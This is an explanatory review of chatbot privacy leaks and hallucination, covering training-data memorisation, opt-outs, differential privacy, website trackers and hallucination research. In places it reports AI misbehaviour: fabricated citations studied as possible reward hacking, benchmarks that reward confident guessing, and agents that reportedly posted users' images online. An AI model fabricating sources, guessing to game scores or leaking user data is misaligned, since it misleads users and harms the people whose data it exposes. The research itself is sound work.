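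The method worked much less well when the researchers paired names and addresses at random, so it seems to rely partly on the resemblance between them. It also failed to recover more addresses after unlearning, which is training designed to suppress particular information. But a mild version of unlearning still left 71 of the 100 addresses recoverable, and a stronger one left 32.

These experiments did not use dialogues, and the largest model had only about 4 billion parameters. They still show that testing a model at release may not be enough if customers can later fine-tune it. Ordinary fine-tuning also does not reliably erase what a model has memorised. When Asante and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 for mathematics and programming, leakage of the Enron addresses did not fall consistently and sometimes rose.

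### Accidental leaks and deliberate attacks

There is good evidence that these leaks seldom affect ordinary users. Luo and colleagues asked their models for lists of email addresses or phone numbers, without naming anyone, and collected 20,000 outputs for each language and type of detail. Very few contained real data. Chat models also leak less than general ones, and most of the attacks on dialogue data relied on token probabilities, which chatbot users normally don't see.

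But none of these studies sampled production traffic, so they don't show how often ordinary users receive someone else's details. A small test can also miss a rare leak, just as it could miss BlenderBot 3's rude replies. Some accidental leaks need no special access. In Carlini and colleagues' first experiment, anyone who typed the right opening words and digits would have received the rest of the social security number. Lee Luda, which could copy its replies from stored messages, gave out personal details in ordinary chats.

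The objection also leaves out the people whose details are in the data, who may never have used the chatbot. For them, a determined attacker is the main danger. A former partner or a debt collector might well know someone's name and a little about their illness. In Furukawa and Oprea's tests, that knowledge raised the success rate for email addresses from 16% to 21%.

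## What protects private conversations?

The surest way to stop a model from memorising a message is to keep that message out of the training data, so protection starts with whether the user has agreed to let their conversations be used for training. Christakis (2026) points out in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that people tell chatbots things they would otherwise tell a doctor or a lawyer, but nothing resembling professional secrecy governs these products. Much therefore depends on each company's terms.

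### Consent and opt-outs

Most major chatbots train on consumer conversations by default, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*. Users of the leading products can opt out, but the opt-outs have exceptions.

ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans allow OpenAI to train on conversations unless the user opts out, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. Opting out covers only new conversations. If a user who has opted out later rates a reply with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Someone who marks down a bad answer about their medication could therefore let OpenAI train on everything they said earlier in that conversation. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data unless they opt in.

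Until 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' Claude chats only if they had opted in. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (Anthropic, 2025) presented the new terms as giving users a choice, which existing users had to make by 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes the same change as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic may now train on chats unless the user disables the setting. If users allow training, Anthropic keeps their chats for five years instead of 30 days. Users kept control over training after the July 2026 policy changes, but ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such policies, notes that Anthropic may use some content, such as flagged chats, even after a user opts out.

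When a Gemini user turns off the Keep Activity setting, Google does not train its models on future chats unless the user sends feedback. But the company still uses the chats to protect itself and the public, sometimes with the help of human reviewers, and it can still turn them into anonymised data to improve its services, according to Google (2026). In an earlier notice, Google (2025) said that it kept reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deleted their activity.

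An opt-out also protects only the account holder. If a woman asks a chatbot how to support her sister through a divorce, the sister has no way to opt out.

### Removing duplicates and personal details

A company can remove duplicates from the chats it has collected, since repetition makes memorisation much more likely. In 2022, a team led by Nikhil Kandpal found that language models generated a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. The usual tools look for long identical stretches of text or nearly identical documents, so they would catch an email signature copied into hundreds of messages but miss a door code that a family mentions in a dozen differently worded messages.

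Zhang and colleagues suggest training on each conversation as a whole to avoid the duplicates created by splitting it into one example per turn. They also suggest having the model copy details such as phone numbers from the conversation, so it doesn't have to learn to generate them.

In the cyberattack reports used in *CTIGuardian* (Batan Arachchige, Vatsalan and colleagues, 2025), details such as port 80, a standard setting for web traffic, recur in many records. Removing all this repetition would make the model less useful. A model can also memorise text that appears only once.

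Companies try to remove personal information from conversations. One program looks for patterns, such as strings of digits that resemble phone numbers, while a classifier marks names, places and organisations. The software then deletes these details or replaces them with labels.

Tools that remove identifying details always miss some. In 2017, a system built by Franck Dernoncourt's team found about 97% of the identifying details in a standard collection of medical records. At that rate, 300,000 details would remain in a dataset that contained ten million. Chats are probably harder to clean than medical records because people misspell names, use nicknames and write numbers as words. Batan Arachchige and colleagues note that redaction tools struggle with disguised details. Jennifer King of Stanford University says in ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) that there is very little transparency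 about what chatbot companies remove. Outsiders therefore can't easily check how well the companies do.

A person may still be recognisable after every name and number is removed from a chat. Suppose a cleaned chat reads "I'm [NAME], the only midwife on [ISLAND], and I've started drinking again". If the rest of the chat mentions the lighthouse and the Tuesday ferry, a neighbour could easily work out who wrote it. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues found that language models could infer traits such as location, income and sex from people's Reddit posts with up to 85% accuracy, and that common anonymisation tools did not prevent this. A company could also delete details such as the job, the lighthouse and the ferry, but deleting all such details would leave little text for training.

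### Differentially private training

Differential privacy avoids the problem of deciding which details are sensitive. It limits how much any single record can affect the finished model.

Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them contains an extra record, such as one chat. M is the training procedure, which includes some randomness, and S is any set of possible results. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every S,

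$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Epsilon (ε) determines the largest factor by which the extra record can change the probability of a result. Delta (δ) is a small additional allowance, which developers usually set far below one divided by the number of records.

Suppose one chat contains the door code 4071. A model trained without that chat might still give the code by luck one time in 10,000 when asked for it. The table shows how much including the chat in the training data could raise this chance, ignoring delta. The last column is about an attacker who starts with even odds that the chat was in the data and then examines the model.

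| Epsilon | Largest factor (e^ε) | Highest chance of revealing the code | Attacker's highest certainty that the chat was included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.027% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.074% | 88% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 29.8% | 99.97% |

At epsilon 1, the code is still almost impossible to get from the model, but at epsilon 8 the guarantee would allow a leak in nearly three out of ten attempts. These are worst cases, and actual leakage is usually much lower. When Carlini and colleagues planted secrets in training data, even noise too weak to give a meaningful guarantee made the secrets' exposure negligible.

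To obtain the guarantee, developers change how the model learns from each batch of examples. Training normally uses a gradient, a list of adjustments to the model's parameters that would make the text in the batch more probable. In private training, the program computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each example and clips it, which means shortening it if its length ‖gᵢ‖ exceeds a limit C:

$$\bar{g}_i = g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right)$$

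With C = 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has a length of 5, shrinks to (0.6, 0.8). A gradient shorter than 1 stays as it is. A chat with an unusual detail may have a very long gradient, but clipping limits its influence.

The program then adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise and divides by the number of examples in the batch, B:

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_i \bar{g}_i + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

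The last term is noise, drawn separately for each parameter from a bell curve, with a typical size of σC. In a batch of 1,000 chats with C = 1 and σ = 1, one chat can change the average by at most 0.001. The noise typically changes each parameter by about the same amount, which hides the chat's contribution. If all 1,000 chats push in the same direction, they can change the average by up to 1, so the model can still learn what they have in common.

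Each training step reveals a little about the data, so the program keeps a running total and stops before the total exceeds a chosen limit, the privacy budget. If each step had an epsilon of 0.01, the epsilons would add up to 10 after 1,000 steps. Because the worst case is very unlikely to occur at every step, a tighter formula gives a total of about 1.8, but raises delta by one in a million.

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model it had pretrained with differential privacy (epsilon at most 2, delta about one in nine billion). Google prompted the model with 50-token passages from its training data and found no sign that it had memorised the 50 tokens that followed.

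The guarantee greatly reduced the model's quality. Google rated VaultGemma as roughly comparable to ordinary models from five years earlier. It answered about 11% of the questions in a standard trivia test correctly, compared with about 40% for a Gemma 3 model of the same size trained without differential privacy. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, VaultGemma scored 68% and the Gemma 3 model 74%. Trivia probably suffered more because clipping and noise suppress rare facts in the same way as secrets.

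How much protection the guarantee gives also depends on what counts as one record. For VaultGemma, a record was a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or about 760 words. If someone's details appear in four sequences, the combined epsilon for that person rises fourfold, from 2 to 8, which moves it from the second row of the table to the third. This may help explain why models with a guarantee for each sentence still leaked about 3% of personal details in a 2023 study led by Nils Lukas.

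Google may also use differential privacy for some Gemini chats. According to its *About personalization with Connected Apps*, when Gemini draws on a user's other apps, Google either reduces the personal information in those interactions or applies techniques such as differential privacy before training on them, except when dealing with abuse or harm. Google still tells people not to connect apps containing confidential information they wouldn't want it to use for training.

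### Unlearning and output filters

The most reliable way to remove private text from a trained model is to retrain the model from scratch without that text, but this takes far too much computation to do for every deletion request. Unlearning approximates the result with less computation. A common method adjusts the model's parameters to make the unwanted text less probable, while continuing to train on other text so that the model stays useful. Batan Arachchige and colleagues point out that this requires access to the model's internals, can still take a lot of computation and may also erase useful knowledge.

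Unlearning also often hides information without removing it, which is why Li and colleagues could still recover many of the Enron addresses afterwards. In 2024, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. The models kept 21% of the targeted knowledge on average, but 83% after quantisation, a routine form of compression that rounds the parameters to a small set of values. Unlearning had probably changed the parameters so little that many rounded to the same values as they would have without it.

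Removing data completely can also have side effects. In 2022, a team led by Nicholas Carlini removed the most strongly memorised examples from an image classifier's training data and retrained the classifier. The new model memorised other examples that had previously been safe.

An output filter checks a model's replies without changing the model. The simplest version blocks any reply containing a long exact match with the training data. A team led by Daphne Ippolito built a filter in 2022 that caught every such match, but the researchers could still get memorised text out of the model by asking for it in a slightly different style. Phone numbers are too short for this method to catch. A filter could block all phone numbers, but then the chatbot couldn't give a user a plumber's number.

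Batan Arachchige and colleagues tried using a second language model as the filter. They first fine-tuned two Llama 2 models on reports about cyberattacks, then prompted them with passages that had the sensitive details removed. The models returned between 12% and 22% of the sensitive items in the training data, depending on the type of item. Some of these, such as port 80, would have been easy to guess.

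One filter refuses requests for sensitive details, including indirect ones, such as a prompt that gives the start of an internet address for the model to complete. It also redacts such details from replies. Its developers found that it balanced privacy and usefulness better than Presidio, a tool that finds and redacts personal information. They did not test it on ordinary chats, where it is much harder to tell which details are private.

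### Trackers on chatbot websites

None of these methods protects a conversation from the website that hosts the chatbot. Many of these sites include trackers, pieces of code from companies such as Google and Meta that record what visitors do, usually for advertising or to analyse how people use the site.

Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues audited 42 chatbot sites in *Penny for Your Prompts* (October 2026). They opened accounts, entered test prompts, moved between conversations and recorded everything the browser sent. Twenty-one sites sent conversation titles to trackers, and nine sent the user's exact prompt.

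| What the site sent to trackers | General-purpose chatbots (25 sites) | Chatbots for education, health or law (17 sites) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation title | 13 | 8 |
| Exact prompt | 4 | 5 |
| Conversation title or prompt, and the user's email address | 11 | 8 |
| Both of these to the same company | 8 | 7 |

The titles leaked because the sites use a conversation's name as the title of its web page, and trackers routinely collect page titles. If a user writes "I lost my job last month and keep having panic attacks", the chatbot might name the conversation "Panic attacks after job loss". On a shopping site, the page title would be something like "Men's Running Shoes".

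The researchers then looked more closely at nine of the general-purpose sites. Six sent a title or prompt to trackers as soon as the user submitted a message, and all nine sent the title when the user went back to an earlier conversation. You.com put the prompt in the web address, which trackers also collect. For each prompt, it sent Google an average of 92 requests containing the prompt. On some sites, Microsoft Clarity, a tool that lets site owners replay a visitor's session, collected the text on the page itself.

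A company that has both the email address and the conversation can link them to a real person. Some sites sent the address only as a hash, a code calculated from it. This offers little protection against an advertising company that already has the address, because the company can calculate the same hash and compare the two codes. AI Lawyer, a legal chatbot, sent the email address and the conversation title to Meta and ByteDance in the same request. Other sites sent trackers two prompts that the researchers had written for the test, one about anxiety and one asking about someone's immigration status.

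The audit shows what the trackers received, but not whether anyone read it or used it for advertising. Bekos and colleagues tested the sites from the eastern United States in May 2026 and accepted all cookies. They did not test phone apps or paid plans. ChatGPT and Grok later removed the trackers that had collected titles, and TheLawGPT fixed its leak after the researchers reported it, so at least some of these problems are easy to solve. Several companies had told users that they did not share data for targeted advertising, even though advertising trackers on their sites were collecting details of conversations.

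*Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 chatbots with a single prompt, "pregnancy test near me", and found that 17 shared information with at least one outside company. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent Microsoft Clarity readable text from both the prompt and the reply. Private chat modes, where available, reduced tracking substantially.

Gemini was one of the three chatbots that contacted no outside companies, but it sent page titles to Google Analytics, which Google also owns. Counting only outside recipients therefore makes a company with its own trackers look more private than it may be.

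Phone apps can also leak parts of conversations. In *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues at IMDEA Networks, a Spanish research institute, studied the websites of nine chatbot services and the Android apps of eight of them. All nine services used at least one outside advertising or tracking service. Six of the websites and three of the apps disclosed material from conversations, such as titles, prompts, web addresses or screenshots. Some trackers became active only after the user accepted optional cookies, so refusing those cookies helps.

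### Shared links and exposed chats

Some services gave conversations permanent web addresses that anyone could open without logging in, so a tracker that received the address could have retrieved the whole chat, not just its title. IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* reports that Grok and Perplexity sent such addresses to trackers, including Meta's. This does not show that outsiders actually read the chats.

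Users also make chats public themselves, sometimes without realising how far they will spread. In summer 2025, thousands of ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google's search results, including one about managing depression without medication. Users had created public links with ChatGPT's sharing feature, and nothing stopped search engines from listing the pages. OpenAI withdrew the feature and worked with search engines to remove the results, according to TechRound.

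*Chatbot Confessions* (2026), a study of shared conversations from ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google's chatbot, found that 60% of the private details in longer conversations came in the last quarter. The researchers suggest that people may become less careful as a conversation goes on. The reason could instead be practical, such as users adding their name and address at the end so the chatbot can finish a letter. Someone who checks only the start of a long chat before sharing it will miss most of what they have disclosed.

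AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, can also leak private material. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted images from ChatGPT users online (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*). *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked* (The Jerusalem Post) reports that there were 53 images and that OpenAI declined to say whether they were AI-generated or identified real people.

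## Why do models state false things confidently?

A hallucinated phone number is wrong, unlike a leaked one, which does harm because it is correct. But it is just as well formed, and readers can't tell from the wording that it is wrong. Models hallucinate partly because of their training text and partly because of how developers train and score them.

### Unsupported replies in the training data

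To teach chatbots to discuss facts, researchers collected dialogues in which crowdworkers chatted about a topic with a short text about it in front of them. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (2022), Dziri, Milton and colleagues checked how closely the crowdworkers kept to the text in three such datasets. Two linguists marked each sampled reply as hallucinated if the text did not support all of it. They then judged 200 replies per dataset from each of three models fine-tuned on this data.

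| Who wrote the replies | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62.0% | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| DoHA, which processes the text and the conversation separately | 68.5% | 72.5% | 78.0% |
| CTRL, a GPT-2 trained to stay close to the text | 36.0% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

The definition covers true facts that the text omits, as well as opinions and personal experiences, which made up more than half of the human hallucinations. The figure therefore doesn't mean that people were wrong in six replies out of ten. But a remark such as "I saw it with my brother" is always false when a chatbot writes it, even though it may be true when a crowdworker does.

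GPT-2 and DoHA hallucinated more than the people who wrote their training data, so the data can't be the only cause. Dziri and colleagues suspected random sampling during decoding, among other things, but did not test this. CTRL hallucinated much less on Wizard of Wikipedia, but 42% of its replies there were supported by the source text yet unhelpful, mostly because it copied long passages that didn't fit the conversation.

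### Errors from perfect data

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that a pretrained model would produce some false statements even if developers could remove every false statement from its training data. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

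Their proof links generating statements to classifying them. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones. Imagine a test in which half the items come from the true training text and half are random picks from E. The model's own probabilities serve as the classifier: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The model's rate of false statements, err, then satisfies

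$$\text{err} \ge 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err_class is the share of test items the classifier gets wrong. Delta (δ) measures poor calibration as the gap between the total probability the model assigns to statements above the cutoff and the share of real text those statements make up.

If one person's birthday is missing from the data, a model might give each of the 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. The cutoff is 1/364 because 364 of the dates are false. Every date falls below the cutoff, so the classifier rejects them all. It is wrong only about the true date, which makes up half the test, so err_class is 1/2. Delta is zero because no date is above the cutoff. The formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is almost the same as the model's actual rate of 364/365.

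The factor of two comes from comparing the test with what the model generates. A false statement above the cutoff makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model produces it with a probability of more than 1/|E|. A calibrated model gives the statements below the cutoff the same total probability as they have in real text. Few of these statements are valid and each gets at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones can take up little of that total, and the rest goes to false statements.

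Where text follows a pattern, as in spelling, a model can learn to tell valid text from errors, so its error rate can be low. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model has to have seen each one. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, by Kalai and Vempala, ties the error rate for such facts to the share that appear only once in the training data. Suppose the data contain 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of further mentions from the same source would concern people whose birthdays are not in the data. A calibrated model answers questions about such people as readily as the training text did, so it should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions. This problem does not affect Einstein's birthday, which appears in many places.

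Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained very simple models on 10,000 film records, each listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%. They also found that repeating as little as 5% of the training examples could cut hallucination by up to 40%, in both the simple models and fine-tuned language models. Developers remove duplicates partly to protect privacy, so protecting privacy may conflict with reducing hallucination.

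### Assumptions and objections

The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors and that users' questions resemble those in the training data. Neither assumption is realistic, but Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the assumptions fail. The once-only result also assumes that each question has a single correct answer that other facts do not help to predict, which fits questions about birthdays better than most questions people ask a chatbot.

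Calibration matters more. Pretraining pushes delta towards zero, because when delta is not zero, scaling the probabilities above the cutoff up or down would reduce the training loss. Later training can undo this. After pretraining, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was correct, but they matched less well after reinforcement learning. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated in the theorem's sense because it abstains far more often than people do in the training text. The theorem therefore explains why pretrained models hallucinate but doesn't prove that finished chatbots must hallucinate.

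*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) describes hallucinations as an unavoidable by-product of the ability to generalise and compares them to optical illusions. A model that goes beyond its data will sometimes be wrong, but that doesn't justify presenting a weak guess as a fact.

Another objection is that Kalai and Vempala's original framework defines a fact as a statement that belongs to the source of the training text (*Innovation*, 2026). A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore count as hallucinating if it said something true that Wikipedia omits. The later version avoids this by allowing any set of statements to be defined as errors.

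Chatbots are notorious for inventing references, which is harder to explain this way. Authors, publishers and libraries all list the same titles, so few references should appear only once in the training data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, acknowledge this and suggest that a neural network may be worse than a database at storing titles. Their suggestion is closer to a rival family of theories, which *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) describes as treating models as lossy compressors of knowledge. On that view, the model loses details much as a heavily compressed photograph does.

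### Why guessing pays

Developers could train a model to abstain when it is likely to be wrong, but the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday then has an expected score of 1/365, compared with zero for abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues propose charging for errors and stating the charge in the question. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of

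$$p - (1 - p)\frac{t}{1 - t}$$

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. The table shows what happens to two guesses as the penalty rises.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

At a confidence threshold of 0.75, a model should answer if it is 80% sure but abstain if it is 60% sure. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

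They also tried a simple remedy on four leading models released in 2025. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but lowered accuracy for all four, with Gemini 3 Pro falling from 71% to 61%, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected it. When the prompt offered half a point for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as a one-point penalty for errors, the remedy raised every model's score. When the reward was increased to match penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero on the penalty scale without the remedy, which is worse than if they had never answered.

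These results show that accuracy scores reward guessing, but not that the scores cause models to hallucinate. Some evidence that they do comes from training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers to maths problems without severely harming performance, especially in larger models. Preference training may add the confident tone, because according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones, and the model trained to score replies learns to score those answers higher.

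*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested openly available models at different stages of training on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% in pretrained models to 56.7% in those with further training. Asking for sources made the further-trained models fabricate much more, but did not consistently do so in the pretrained ones. A program trained to judge answers only by surface features of their citations rated the further-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because those answers contained more citations.

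A bad incentive seems to explain this, but Naboulsi had predicted that the increase would be greatest where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it was not. The models might instead have been following the instruction to provide sources. Naboulsi's verdict on the incentive explanation is "possibly, but not proven", and settling the question would require changing the reward during training.

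### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

The people who write example replies for fine-tuning often know things the model has not learned. An expert's answer about a rare drug interaction may teach the model that fact, but may also teach it to give specific answers without any basis for them.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this idea on PaLM 2, a Google model. They asked it each question many times, with different example questions in the prompt, and labelled a fact unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on various mixtures of known and unknown facts.

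The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. If the researchers stopped training after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when performance on separate questions peaked, the model had learned few of these facts, and they did little harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its answers to other questions had got worse. When every training example was unknown, accuracy on questions the model had previously answered reliably was 95.6% with early stopping and 55.8% after 50 passes.

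The effect was close to linear. The researchers estimated that learning a full dataset of known facts would add 7.3 percentage points to overall accuracy, while learning a full dataset of unknown facts would subtract 8.3. Removing the unknown facts avoided most of the drop in accuracy. The researchers used falling accuracy as a stand-in for hallucination, so their results don't show how confident the wrong answers would have sounded in a conversation.

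*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports findings that may explain why fine-tuning on new facts can cause hallucinations. After a model learns a new answer, that answer becomes more probable even in unrelated contexts. For instance, a model fine-tuned on the fact that an obscure village is in Hubbard County may start placing other villages there too.

### Signals of knowing and not knowing

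*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the incentive argument. It argues that these models have no knowledge or uncertainty to report, only more and less probable text, so better scoring can't make them honest about what they don't know. However, researchers have found something inside models that tracks which questions they can answer, whether or not it counts as knowledge.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied Google's Gemma 2 models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into simpler features. They found one feature that was active when the model could recall facts about a name and another that was active when it could not. The film title "12 Angry Men" activated the first and "20 Angry Men" the second. The same features also distinguished known from unknown athletes, songs and cities, and they found similar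 features in Llama 3.1.

They then changed the strength of these features in the chat version of the smaller Gemma model. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name feature made the model decline almost every question, even about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the familiar-name feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the larger models. The unfamiliar-name feature seems to work partly by suppressing the step that retrieves facts about a name. A feature for names has a limit, however, since a model may recognise a politician but have no record of the politician's birthday.

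In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters at the point just before a reply begins. They subtracted the score of the best token for starting an abstention, such as "I don't know", from the score of the best token for starting an answer. When they compared an answerable question with an unanswerable one, this difference was higher for the answerable question about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But on average the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

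The parts of a model that favour answering act in its earlier layers, and those that favour abstaining act later, often too weakly to reverse the result. For one unanswerable question, the final logit difference was 3.25, which makes the best answering token about 26 times as probable as the best abstaining token at a temperature of 1. A small program that used the activity of these parts to decide whether to answer was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the models. The models therefore had some of the information needed to abstain, but it had too little effect.

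Models may not have an internal warning signal for every error. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that models often lack the internal information to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. It cites errors that models make with high confidence and truth detectors that fail on new kinds of questions. Nguyen and colleagues tested questions that had no answer or lacked the necessary information, which are probably easier to spot than a wrong date for a real event. Better incentives can help a model act on a warning signal only if it has one.

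### Errors that grow in conversation

A model generates each token from all the text before it, including its own mistakes. If a chatbot wrongly says that the town library opened in 1911 and the user asks who was mayor at the time, the most natural continuation is the name of the mayor in 1911. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) attributes the rise in hallucinations later in conversations to errors carried forward like this. Dziri and colleagues suggested that training contributes, because a model learns to predict each token after text that people wrote and so gets little practice at continuing from its own errors.

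Models can also state false things because a user's question contains a false premise. If a user asks "When did the shipping magnate who founded our library die?" and no magnate founded it, any date the model gives implies that one did. The model would have to point out the error instead of completing the expected pattern. Nguyen and colleagues cite large evaluations in which even leading models did not reliably decline to answer questions with false premises, and neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably solved the problem. Dziri and colleagues found replies that went along with unsupported claims in the human dialogues they audited, so models trained on those dialogues had examples to copy.

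The two problems can make each other worse. A user who believes the chatbot's wrong date may ask which architect won the 1911 competition to design the library. The user's question now assumes the chatbot's mistake is true, so the conversation contains two statements that support the mistake and none that contradict it.

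## How often do current models hallucinate, and what reduces it?

Published hallucination rates for recent models range from less than 1% of claims to more than 80%. The rates vary mainly because studies ask different questions, and a model that is nearly always right about everyday topics can be wrong about most obscure ones. They also depend on whether the model can search the web and on what each study counts as a hallucination.

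### Ordinary use

In August 2025, OpenAI compared GPT-5 with older models on ChatGPT production traffic, with web browsing on. For the version that reasons before answering, 4.5% of claims were incorrect, as noted earlier, and 4.8% of replies contained at least one major incorrect claim. For the faster version, gpt-5-main, the rates were 9.6% and 11.6%.

The reasoning version averaged 7.2 correct claims per reply, which, with the 4.5% rate, implies about 0.34 incorrect claims per reply. Only about one reply in 21 had a major error, so most of the errors must have been minor or clustered in a few replies. The older o3 made 7.7 correct claims and about 1.1 incorrect ones per reply, so GPT-5 made fewer errors mainly because a smaller share of its claims were wrong, and only slightly because it made fewer claims.

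Aigazine, a news site, reports the results of a later OpenAI test, which used thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Replies with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5.1 did worse than the model it replaced, so newer models are not always more accurate. GPT-5 Thinking was in both tests. Its rate of incorrect claims fell from 4.5% in the first to 1.1% in the second, but the share of its replies with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. The prompts, the length of the replies or the grading must have changed between the tests, so these results don't show that ChatGPT's error rate fell from 4.5% to 0.8%.

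### Prompts that caused errors before

OpenAI's 2026 system cards mostly report results on prompts that are likely to cause errors. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to ChatGPT, describes three sets of prompts. One resembles fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations, another consists of conversations in which users flagged a factual error by an earlier model, and the third contains difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A grading model with web access checks the replies for errors.

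OpenAI's July *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the September card for GPT-6 Astra use only the flagged conversations. The table's results for GPT-5.5 Instant come from Techyes, and those for GPT-6 Sol come from Pogorelec's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026).

| New model | Compared with | Prompts | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | High-stakes | 52.5% fewer |
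| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | Flagged by users | 37.3% fewer |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | GPT-5.5 | Flagged by users | Slightly fewer |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.5 Instant | All three sets | Roughly 60% fewer |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Flagged by users | Substantially fewer |
| GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | Flagged by users | About half as many |

These are relative changes, so a 60% reduction could mean a fall from 50% to 20% or from 5% to 2%. OpenAI expects absolute rates to be much higher on flagged conversations than in production.

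The flagged conversations may also make new models look more accurate than they are. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, but their errors are unrelated. On the questions that the first model got wrong, the second would be wrong only 10% of the time, so it would look far more accurate even though it is no better overall. This bias arises whenever the set includes the older model's errors. The set also contains only errors that users noticed, so it leaves out the most convincing ones.

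For the July card, OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 Sol in conditions closer to real use, by having it write a new final reply to each of a set of past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow training on their data. OpenAI described the rate of fabricated facts as very low, but cautioned that the automatic judge for this category was imprecise. OpenAI also predicted that the model would conceal its uncertainty about 10% less often than GPT-5.5.

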